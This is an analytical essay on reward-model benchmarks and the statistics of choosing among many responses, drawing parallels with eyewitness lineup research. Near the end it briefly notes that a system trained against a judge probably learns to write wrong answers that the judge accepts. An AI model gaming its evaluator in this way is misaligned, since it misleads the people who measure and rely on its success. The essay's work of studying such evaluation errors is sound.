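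Judge models that rank all four responses together may change their ranking when the prompt is reworded. *RMGAP* words each prompt three ways and measures how often a model ranks the four responses in exactly the same order all three times. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B keeps the same order 58% of the time. The much larger Qwen3-235B, ranking the responses as a list, does so only 16% of the time, although it puts the right response first just as often (49.3%). The measure is strict, because swapping the two worst responses counts as a failure. But a tester who uses a judge's whole ranking, and not just its first choice, should still repeat the question in different words.

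### How much harder RewardBench 2 is

*RewardBench 2* contains 1,865 prompts in six areas, and in all but one subset each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench, which uses pairs. *RewardBench 2* presents this drop as evidence that the new benchmark is more challenging. Most of its prompts come from unpublished conversations between people and chatbots and may well be harder, but showing four options instead of two also lowers scores.

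The paper gives both scores for 17 reward models that its team trained. Excluding three trained on deliberately reversed preferences, the remaining 14 averaged 82.9% on RewardBench and 63.8% on RewardBench 2, a drop of 19 points. The formula, applied to each model's RewardBench score, predicts an average of 66.1% on sets of four, so the format alone could account for 17 of the 19 points. If, on each question, a model instead either reliably picked the right answer or chose at random, the format would account for only about 9 points.

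The truth is probably between these two figures. RewardBench mixes very easy pairs with hard ones, which makes the formula overstate the effect of the format. If the same flaw in every wrong response reliably misled the models, the format could account for even less than 9 points. The Ties subset also has its own scoring rule, so the averages aren't fully comparable. Still, the 20 points shouldn't be read as a measure of how much harder the new material is.

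Testers could settle this with little extra work. For a scalar reward model, RewardBench 2 already produces a score for each response, so they could compare the correct response with each wrong one and report accuracy on pairs as well. For now, the formula gives a rough conversion. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which has the highest overall score in the paper, scored 66.3% on following precise instructions. That corresponds to about 83% on pairs, so the result is better than it looks next to typical RewardBench scores.

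*RewardBench 2* tests each judge model in two ways. In one, the judge picks the best of four responses, and in the other, it rates each response separately from 1 to 10. The paper reports the better result, so comparing two judges' scores takes extra care because they may come from different formats.

### Ten responses, or 32

The same arithmetic leads to a different conclusion about RewardMATH, the 2024 benchmark with nine wrong solutions for each correct one. If only the number of options had changed, a model with 95% on RewardBench's mathematics pairs should still have scored about 77% among ten, but most models scored about 30% or less. So most of the drop must have come from changes to the solutions themselves, including the removal of the stylistic difference between human and machine solutions. We would expect a model that is right on 73% of pairs to score 30% among ten.

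RMB, another benchmark from 2024, covers 49 kinds of real-world request. According to *RMGAP*, RMB introduced best-of-N accuracy, which requires a model to rank the preferred response above all the others in its set. A judge model decided which responses were better, rather than a check of correctness. Mistaken labels are a bigger problem in larger sets. If each supposedly wrong response has a 5% chance of being at least as good as the preferred one, the chance that a set contains such a mistake is 5% with one wrong response, 14% with three, 37% with nine and 80% with 31. This may be one reason to prefer small sets when labels are uncertain.

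Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the benchmark by Frick and colleagues, has 32 responses to each prompt in its correctness section. The prompts come from five existing tests of language models, on subjects such as mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Several of the 32 responses can be correct. A reward model with a d′ of 1 picks a correct response 17% of the time if only one is correct, but 91% if half are. A best-of-32 score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many responses were correct.

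### What a larger set can reveal

If reward models differed only in d′, sets of any size would rank them in the same order, and larger sets would just be more efficient. Suppose d′ is 1 and a tester wants to estimate it as precisely as with 1,000 separate pairs. About 660 sets of four are enough if the tester records only whether the model chose correctly. Comparing the correct response with each of the three wrong ones gives more information, so about 540 sets are enough. The gain comes from having more wrong responses per prompt, and a tester can keep it while still reporting accuracy on pairs.

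Larger sets become more than a convenience when models differ in the spread of their scores. Recall the two models that were both right on 76% of pairs, although model B gave correct responses a higher average score and twice the spread. The difference between them grows with the number of options:

| Options | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 76% |
| 4 | 55% | 63% |
| 32 | 17% | 41% |

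Model B scores some correct responses so high that they beat any number of wrong ones. It would be a much better choice for best-of-32, but a test on pairs would not show this at all. This is a good argument for testing with about as many responses as the system will choose from, though its strength depends on how much real reward models differ in this way.

### Whether larger sets predict best-of-N better

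*RewardBench 2* tested how well its scores predict performance in best-of-16. The team took prompts from seven existing tests of skills such as math, programming and factual knowledge, and had a language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 responses to each. They deliberately chose a fairly weak language model because stronger ones got so many responses right that the choice among them hardly mattered. For each of 113 reward models, they then calculated how well the system would have done by always using the response that the reward model scored highest. The correlation between these results and the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores was 0.87.

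That is a strong correlation, but it doesn't show that four options predict better than two. The 17 reward models mentioned earlier allow a comparison, because the paper gives their scores on several benchmarks as well as their best-of-16 results. These are the correlations calculated from those figures:

| Benchmark | Responses per question | All 17 models | Without the 3 trained on reversed preferences |
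|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2 | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| RM-Bench | 2 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| PPE, human preference | 2 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| PPE, correctness | from sets of 32 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| RewardBench 2 | 4 | 0.91 | 0.65 |

Every benchmark looks excellent when all 17 models are included, but three of those models were trained on reversed preferences and do badly at everything. Almost any test would put them last, which raises all the correlations. Without them, RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-16 better than the original RewardBench but worse than two other benchmarks that use pairs. The number of options evidently matters less than the content of the prompts and responses.

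Even this ranking of benchmarks is uncertain. With 14 models, a correlation of 0.65 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.9, which includes most of the other values in the column. The models also share training data and starting points, so they provide less evidence than 14 unrelated ones would. None of these papers reports a clean experiment, which would score the same responses both as pairs and as larger sets and see which result better predicts best-of-N performance.

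### Why none of them predicts reinforcement learning

The team behind *RewardBench 2* also used each of the 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The reward models fall into groups by how they relate to it:

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
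|---|---|---|---|
| 9 from the same model family, with matching training prompts | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 2 from the same family, with other training prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| 3 built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores were also the best at choosing among 16 responses, but the worst of these 14 for training. The benchmark scores of the nine in the first row spanned almost 19 points, but their results after training were practically the same. Across all 14, the correlation with results after PPO is −0.72 for RewardBench 2 scores and −0.81 for original RewardBench scores.

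A larger set wouldn't solve this problem. Even the best-of-16 results have a correlation of −0.54 with the results after PPO, although they come from the reward model's actual choices among responses from the same language model. One difference is that best-of-N leaves the language model unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning keeps changing it, so it produces responses unlike those in any fixed test. The paper itself attributes the poor results to the mismatch in model family or training prompts. It advises developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own language model instead of using the finished reward model.

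A low benchmark score is still a useful warning for reinforcement learning. The three reward models trained on reversed preferences scored between 6.1% and 41.4% on RewardBench 2, and PPO with them gave averages from 38.0 to 56.4. But the correlation between benchmark scores and performance after reinforcement learning can change sign depending on which models are included. Liu and colleagues reported a strong positive relationship for RM-Bench, but the correlation among these 14 models is −0.72.

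*Personalized RewardBench* uses even fewer models. Its pairs test whether a reward model can tell which response suits a particular user. The paper compares the benchmark's ranking of six scalar reward models with their rankings in best-of-16 and after PPO. The rank correlations were 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two versions of an older benchmark of personal preferences. The paper calls its result a strong correlation, but with six models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. Swapping two neighbouring models in one ranking can change the correlation by as much as 0.29, which is more than the new benchmark's advantage over the older one in best-of-16.

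The comparison also favours the new benchmark because its builders measured performance in use on the benchmark's own questions, with the same personal criteria they had used to write the pairs. They point out that with about a thousand pairs in each subject area, every model's accuracy is precise to within roughly three points. But the correlation is calculated from only six models, so adding a seventh or eighth could still change it completely.

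## When no option is correct, and how often that happens

Drawing more responses makes a correct one more likely but doesn't guarantee one. Police can't be sure that a lineup includes the culprit either, because their suspect may be innocent. Eyewitness researchers therefore test people on lineups with and without the culprit. Most reward-model benchmarks, by contrast, include a correct response in every set.

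### Why experiments leave the culprit out

If every lineup in an experiment contained the culprit, no suspect would be innocent. Witnesses could err only by picking fillers or rejecting the lineup. The experiment would have no false identification rate, which is needed to calculate a diagnosticity ratio or draw an ROC curve.

Witnesses also need a "not present" answer. Without one, every witness who sees a target-absent lineup has to pick someone, and the false identification rate in a fair lineup of six would be 17% whether the witnesses had excellent memories or had seen nothing.

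### What a rejection reveals

Yilmaz, Lebensfeld and Wilson (2022), in *The Reveal Procedure*, tested 3,346 people on lineups with a "not present" button. In the largest of their three experiments, people who took the standard test gave these answers:

| Answer | Culprit present | Culprit absent | Evidence for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the suspect | 75% | 4.5% | guilt, 17 to 1 |
| Picked a filler | 7% | 22.5% | innocence, 3.2 to 1 |
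| Rejected the lineup | 19% | 73% | innocence, 3.8 to 1 |

(The innocent suspect's share is a sixth of all picks when the culprit was absent.)

Picking the suspect was much stronger evidence of guilt than rejecting the lineup was of innocence. Wells, Yang and Smalarz (2015), in *Eyewitness identification*, found the same imbalance consistently across a large number of published experiments.

Filler picks were nearly as informative as rejections, although the usual ROC curve treats both simply as failures to identify the suspect. Starns, Cohen and Rotello (2021), in *Comparing eyewitness identification*, propose a measure that uses every answer, called expected information gain. It is the average amount by which a witness's answer reduces uncertainty about guilt. If $\pi$ is the share of suspects who are guilty and $r$ is the witness's answer,

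$$\text{gain} = H(\pi) - \sum_r P(r)\,H\big(P(\text{guilty} \mid r)\big),$$

where $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ measures uncertainty in bits. With equal numbers of guilty and innocent suspects, uncertainty starts at 1 bit, and the answers in the table remove about 0.42 of it.

A witness's confidence is a good guide to whether an identification is right, but often a much poorer guide to whether a rejection is. In a well-known study by Brewer and Wells, confident rejections were no more accurate than hesitant ones in some conditions. Confidence is a better guide to rejections in showups, where the witness judges only one face. Yilmaz and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Sauerland and colleagues in which confidence strongly predicted whether a showup rejection was correct, and confident rejections were also usually right in the live showups in Bristol. A witness who rejects a lineup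 is judging six faces at once, so their confidence may have little to do with the suspect.

Yilmaz and colleagues therefore added a step they call the reveal procedure. After rejecting the lineup, the witness sees the suspect on screen and reports how sure they are that this person is not the culprit. The witness can't change the rejection to an identification. In a simulation, this step raised the accuracy of high-confidence rejections from 76% to 89% and doubled the share of innocent suspects who were rejected with high confidence, from 11% to 22%.

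The participants watched a 30-second video of a man painting graffiti on a classroom wall, played a tile-matching game for 45 seconds, and then saw a lineup. The table shows how often the culprit really was absent when they rejected the lineup with at least 90% confidence:

| Experiment | Participants | Faces | Standard | Reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,028 | 6 | 83% | 94% |
| Replication of 1 | 1,380 | 6 | 83% | 93% |
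| 2 | 938 | 9 | 87% | 89% |

The difference was significant in the first two experiments but not in the third. In all three, the reveal procedure significantly increased the share of innocent suspects rejected with high confidence but did not significantly change the share for guilty suspects.

In the first experiment, the reveal group rejected 77% of target-absent lineups and the standard group 67%, which is odd because the two procedures are identical until after the rejection. The replication had no such difference and still found the benefit, so the main result is unlikely to be due to chance. However, standard rejections were already fairly good evidence in these experiments, and the benefit of the reveal procedure may be larger or smaller where they are nearly worthless.

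The simulation assumed that witnesses who reject a lineup base their confidence on the average match of all six faces. Yilmaz (2024), in *The Psychology of Lineup Rejections in Eyewitness Identification*, later fitted models to several data sets and concluded that witnesses base it on the best-matching face. This could also explain why the reveal procedure works. In a fair lineup without the culprit, the best match is a filler five times out of six, so the witness's confidence is usually about someone the police already know is innocent.

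Yilmaz also found that rejections are more informative when witnesses are cautious. A cautious witness rejects some lineups in which a face matches quite well and others in which no face matches at all, so the witness's confidence can reflect how well the best face matched. A witness who picks readily rejects only lineups in which no face matches at all.

The reveal procedure requires someone to know which photograph shows the suspect, but the recommended practice is for the officer running the lineup not to know. Yilmaz and colleagues suggest using a computer, or asking witnesses who reject a lineup to rate every face. The second option may have a drawback, because Yilmaz and two colleagues later found that a lineup in which witnesses rate every face gives more information but reduces discriminability.

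A scalar reward model doesn't need a reveal step, because it already scores each response separately. A judge model that reads a list and answers "none of these is correct" is more like the witness. A follow-up question about the one response the tester cares about might get a more useful answer, but this is an inference from the lineup results.

### From a ratio to a probability

How likely an identified suspect is to be guilty depends on how many suspects were guilty to begin with. If a share $\pi$ of suspects are guilty, then a share $\pi \times \text{hit rate}$ of all tests end with the identification of a guilty suspect, and a share $(1-\pi) \times \text{false identification rate}$ end with the identification of an innocent one. Dividing the first by the second gives

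$$\frac{P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{identified})}{P(\text{innocent} \mid \text{identified})} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{\text{hit rate}}{\text{false identification rate}}.$$

The odds of guilt after an identification are the odds before it multiplied by the diagnosticity ratio. Take a witness with a hit rate of 50% and a false identification rate of 6.7%, a ratio of 7.5:

| Guilty suspects | Odds before | Odds after | Probability of guilt |
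|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.83 | 45% |
| 35% | 0.54 | 4.0 | 80% |
| 90% | 9 | 67.5 | 99% |

In the first row, 100 of every 1,000 suspects are guilty, and witnesses identify 50 of them and 60 of the 900 innocent suspects. Most identifications are therefore wrong, even though a guilty suspect is more than seven times as likely to be identified as an innocent one.

In *Estimating the proportion of guilty suspects and posterior probability of guilt*, Cohen, Starns and colleagues (2020) calculate what proportion of suspects must be guilty for an identification to imply at least a 95% probability of guilt, one interpretation of "beyond reasonable doubt". If witnesses identify 46% of guilty suspects and 3% of innocent ones, at least 55% of suspects must be guilty. If witnesses have weaker memories and identify 31% of guilty suspects and 7% of innocent ones, at least 81% must be guilty.

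### How many real suspects are guilty

Experiments usually make half the suspects guilty, but nobody knows the share in real lineups. The only quantitative estimate comes from the robbery division of the Houston police. In *Estimating the reliability of eyewitness identifications from police lineups* (2016), Wixted, Mickes and colleagues analysed 348 lineups from 2013 run by officers who didn't know who the suspect was. They estimated that 35% of the suspects were guilty and 65% innocent.

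We can estimate how many lineups contained the culprit from how often witnesses picked fillers, even without knowing whether any particular suspect was guilty. Witnesses picked the suspect 114 times and a filler 104 times, and rejected 130 lineups. If the lineups were fair, witnesses were as likely to pick an innocent suspect as any one filler. Each of the five fillers was picked about 21 times on average, so we would expect no more than about 21 of the suspect picks to be of innocent people. The other 93 or so suspects must have been guilty, so at least about 27% of the lineups contained the culprit.

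The true share is higher if witnesses failed to identify some guilty suspects. Their confidence gives a clue to how many they missed:

| Confidence | Suspect picks | Filler picks |
|---|---|---|
| High | 71 | 17 |
| Medium | 28 | 33 |
| Low | 15 | 54 |

Most suspect picks were confident, which suggests that guilty suspects usually matched the witness's memory very well. If so, witnesses missed few of them, and the share of suspects who were guilty can't be much above 27%. Wixted and colleagues formalized this reasoning with a signal detection model that jointly estimated the strength of the signals, the three confidence thresholds and the share of guilty suspects. Wixted and Mickes (2025) report in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* that a guilty share of 50% fits the data significantly worse than 35%.

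Wixted and colleagues assumed that signals from guilty faces vary as much as those from innocent ones, because with this number of possible answers the model couldn't estimate both the spread and the guilty share. They had first checked that this assumption fitted data from an experiment with 908 people. But if signals from guilty faces varied more in Houston, many of those faces could have matched strongly while many others matched too weakly for witnesses to pick them. The same counts would then be compatible with a higher guilty share.

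Critics have concentrated on whether the lineups were fair. Steblay and Wells, and separately Fitzgerald and colleagues, argued that innocent suspects may have stood out, perhaps because they fitted the description best. The model would then count some picks of innocent suspects as picks of guilty ones. Wixted and colleagues had given descriptions and lineups to 49 mock witnesses, who picked the suspect 18% of the time, close to the 17% expected by chance. But mock witnesses can't detect every kind of bias. A real witness might have seen the suspect's photograph on social media, or police might have arrested him because he looked like a published picture of the robber.

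Wixted and Mickes replied by fitting a model in which innocent suspects could match the witness's memory better than fillers do. The best fit had no such bias, and the estimated share of suspects who were guilty stayed at 35%. They also tested the original model on a laboratory experiment with 6,230 people, without using the information about which suspects were guilty. It estimated shares of 45% and 60% when the true shares were 50% and 61%.

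Cohen and colleagues ran a broader test with 10,137 decisions from 13 experiments. They repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 decisions with a known share of guilty suspects and used the model to estimate that share. The estimates followed the true share well on average, but the middle 80% of them spanned 15 to 20 percentage points. The Houston estimate is based on only 348 lineups, so it should be even less precise.

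The model also made systematic errors. It overestimated the share of guilty suspects when that share was low, and when the fillers were poor matches it estimated that nearly all suspects were guilty. It underestimated the share when the culprit had a visible weapon. Most of the Houston robberies involved a weapon, so the estimate there could be too high or too low. The data make it plausible that most of the suspects were innocent, but the 65% figure is rough and applies to one type of crime in one city.

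### Raising the share of guilty suspects

Wells, Yang and Smalarz argue that the justice system can control the base rate, the share of lineups in which the suspect is guilty, just as it controls the format of the lineup. They calculated how much that share would have to change to match the effect of various changes in procedure, and found that even modest changes in the share could matter more than the procedures researchers have spent decades studying.

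The 2011 meta-analysis of sequential lineups provides an example of this calculation. If 35% of suspects are guilty, the average ratio for simultaneous lineups (1.86) gives a 50% probability that an identified suspect is guilty, and the ratio for sequential lineups (2.93) gives 61%. Police who kept the simultaneous format could also reach 61% by raising the share of suspects who are guilty from 35% to 46%.

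Switching to sequential lineups would also lose some correct identifications of guilty suspects. If police instead kept simultaneous lineups but stopped testing 24 of the 65 innocent suspects in every 100 lineups, the share of suspects who are guilty would rise to 46%. At the 28% false identification rate for simultaneous lineups, mistaken identifications would fall from about 18 to fewer than 12, and witnesses would identify as many guilty suspects as before.

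This is the argument for requiring evidence against a suspect before any identification test. Wells, Kovera and colleagues (2020) include this requirement in *Policy and procedure recommendations for the collection and preservation of eyewitness identification*, their guidance for the American Psychology-Law Society. The requirement would also keep some guilty suspects out of lineups. The kind of evidence also matters. If police suspect a man because he looks like someone in security footage, he is more likely to be guilty, but if he is innocent, a witness is also more likely to pick him by mistake.

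### Sets with no correct response

The base rate for a reward model is the share of responses that are correct before it judges them. If each response is correct with probability $p$ and the draws are independent, a set of $N$ contains no correct response with probability $(1-p)^N$:

| Correct responses | 4 draws | 16 draws | 32 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 85% | 72% |
| 10% | 66% | 19% | 3% |
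| 50% | 6% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

These figures understate how often no response is correct if $p$ is an average over prompts of different difficulty. Suppose the language model is right half the time on a fifth of the prompts and never right on the rest. Its average is still 10%, but 81% of sets of four contain no correct response, and drawing 32 responses only lowers that share to 80%.

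A benchmark that guarantees a correct response can't show what a reward model does with sets that have none. Removing the correct responses wouldn't be enough, because the usual accuracy score requires the model to pick a response, so every model would score zero. Testers would also need to let the model reject the whole set.

A scalar reward model needs a pass mark to reject every response in a set. Testers could take each set in *RewardBench 2* that has one correct response, remove that response, and count how often the highest-scoring of the remaining three still passes. They already have the scores, so this would take almost no extra work. It would also show how errors add up across a set, which testing responses one at a time does not. If errors are independent, a pass mark that accepts 6.7% of wrong responses will accept at least one in 24% of sets of four wrong responses, and in 89%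 of sets of 32.

For only 6.7% of all-wrong sets of 32 to have a response accepted, the pass mark would have to be high enough that only 0.2% of wrong responses pass. With a d′ of 1.5, raising it that far would cut the share of correct responses that pass from 50% to 9%.

Testers can give a judge model the option of answering "none of these is correct", but the model may not use it. The judges that Tripathi and colleagues tested rarely called a tie, even when neither response was better. Judges may be just as unlikely to reject every response when all of them are wrong, and testers can find out only by including such sets.

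Testers could also add a response that declines to answer, such as "I don't know", and see where it ranks. A well-trained reward model would score it below a correct answer and above a wrong one. Developers could train for this ranking with some preference pairs in which a correct answer beats the abstention and others in which the abstention beats a wrong answer.

The abstention's score would then be the threshold for an acceptable response to that prompt. If the model scores all responses to a prompt too high, the abstention's score rises too, so the comparison still holds. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* proposes letting annotators reject every response, which has a similar purpose. The main risk is that, in reinforcement learning, a reward model that overvalues abstention would train the language model to decline questions it could answer.

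RewardBench 2 already has sets in which declining is correct. Each set in its safety subset has one response that refuses the request and three that comply. A good score on this subset shows that a model can prefer a refusal when the request calls for one, but it doesn't show that the model can tell when all the attempted answers are wrong.

### Sets with several correct responses

RewardBench 2's Ties subset tests the opposite case, in which several responses are correct. Its 102 prompts include "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers and any number of wrong ones. The subset is meant to check that a reward model prefers every right answer to every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer over another.

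The score combines two tests. In the first, the lowest-scoring correct answer must score higher than the highest-scoring wrong one. In the second, the gap between those two must be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest correct answers. Suppose a model gives "red" 3.0, "green" 2.6 and "blue" 2.4, all of them correct. If the best wrong answer, "brown", gets 1.2, the model passes both tests, because the first gap is 1.2 and the second is 0.6. If "brown" gets 2.1, the first gap shrinks to 0.3 and the model passes only the first test.

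Picking a single winner is evidently a different skill from giving equally good answers similar scores. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B scored 96.6 on finding the one response that stayed on topic, but 67.4 on Ties. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the overall leader, scored 81.2 on Ties, and LMUnit-llama3.1-70b, a judge model ranked third overall, scored 90.6.

The second test is especially relevant to reinforcement learning because if "red" scores much higher than "blue", the language model will learn to answer "red" every time, although nothing is wrong with "blue". A wide gap between right and wrong answers also makes it easier to set a pass mark between them. But the Ties score compares only answers to the same prompt, so it can't show whether one pass mark would work for all prompts. And because every prompt has a correct answer, it can't show whether a pass mark would reject every answer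 when all are wrong.

### What errors do to filtering and best-of-N

A system can use a judge as a filter by drawing responses until one passes. The formula for identified suspects then gives the chance that the accepted response is correct. The judge in *OpenDeepThink* accepted 96.4% of correct programming solutions and 37.8% of wrong ones, a ratio of 2.55:

| Correct before filtering | Correct among accepted |
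|---|---|
| 10% | 22% |
| 50% | 72% |
| 90% | 96% |

Drawing more responses doesn't improve these figures, because each accepted response has the same chance of being wrong. In a test with equal numbers of correct and wrong responses, 72% of the accepted ones would be correct. On problems where the language model is right only 10% of the time, more than three quarters of accepted responses would be wrong.

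A stricter pass mark helps if the judge gives finely graded scores, but it can require many more draws. Raising the share of correct responses from 10% overall to 90% among those accepted means raising the odds from 1:9 to 9:1, so the judge must accept correct responses at 81 times the rate of incorrect ones. With a d′ of 1.5 and equal spreads, a pass mark that strict accepts only 3% of correct responses, and the system needs about 290 draws for each response it accepts.

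Wells, Yang and Smalarz's argument about base rates applies here too. If a judge accepts correct responses 7.5 times as often as incorrect ones, increasing the share of correct responses from 10% to 20% raises the share of accepted responses that are correct from 45% to 65%. Getting the same improvement from the judge alone would take a ratio of about 17. Improving the language model that writes the responses may therefore help more than improving the judge.

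Best-of-N depends on the very highest scores. Suppose that 10% of responses are correct and the reward model scores every correct response above 99% of the wrong ones. The remaining 1% of wrong responses have a feature that the model overvalues, and they outscore everything. Pairwise accuracy is 99%. Best-of-N succeeds only if the set contains a correct response and none of the overvalued ones, which has a probability of $0.991^N - 0.891^N$:

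| N | 1 | 4 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choice | 10% | 33% | 71% | 74% | 72% | 56% | 10% |

Drawing more responses helps up to 24 draws, because the set is more likely to contain a correct one. After that, the growing chance of drawing an overvalued response outweighs the benefit, and with 256 draws the system does no better than if it used the first response it drew. The fault appears only at the far left of an ROC curve, where 1% of wrong responses score higher than every correct one, so a test on a few hundred pairs could easily miss it.

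Filtering does better in this example. If the pass mark is just low enough to accept every correct response, and the system uses the first response that passes, it will be right 92% of the time and need about nine draws on average. Because it doesn't search for the highest score, it doesn't favor overvalued responses.

The advantage disappears on prompts that the language model never answers correctly. Only overvalued responses pass on these prompts, so a system that keeps drawing until something passes will always give a wrong answer. With a limit of 32 draws, it would give a wrong answer 28% of the time and no answer the other 72%, while best-of-32 would always give a wrong one. The limit serves the same purpose as the "not present" button, since it makes it possible to choose none of the options.

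### Correcting a judge's pass rate

The base rate also distorts the results when testers use a judge to measure how often a system succeeds. Write $h$ for the share of correct responses the judge accepts, also called its sensitivity, and $f$ for the share of wrong responses it accepts, which is 1 minus its specificity. If the true success rate is $p$, the judge will report a pass rate of

$$q = p\,h + (1-p)\,f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{q-f}{h-f}.$$

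Epidemiologists use the same correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

If the *OpenDeepThink* judge passes 50% of a system's solutions, the corrected success rate is $(0.50-0.378)/(0.964-0.378)$, or 21%. The judge would pass 38% of the solutions from a system that never succeeded. Its errors also make systems look more alike, shrinking a true difference of 20 percentage points to 12 in the reported rates.

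The correction needs good estimates of $h$ and $f$, which the tester must measure on responses already known to be correct or wrong. If the tester measures $f$ on only 100 wrong responses, the standard error of $f$ is about 5 percentage points, and that alone adds about 6.5 points to the standard error of the corrected rate. The two rates must also be accurate for the system under test. If its developers trained it against the same judge, it has probably learned to write wrong responses that the judge accepts. The real $f$ would then be higher than the measured one, and the corrected success rate would still be too high.

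The Houston analysis suggests a check for cases where the tester doesn't know which responses are correct. The tester could add one response with a deliberate error to each set. Suppose each set has eight responses, including the planted one, and the reward model picks the planted response 4% of the time. If the planted response is as convincing as the other wrong responses, each of them also gets about 4% of the picks. At most seven other responses in a set can be wrong, so together they account for at most about 28% of all choices. As with the fillers in the Houston lineups, the estimate depends on how convincing the planted errors are. If the planted errors are too obvious, the reward model will look more accurate than it is.
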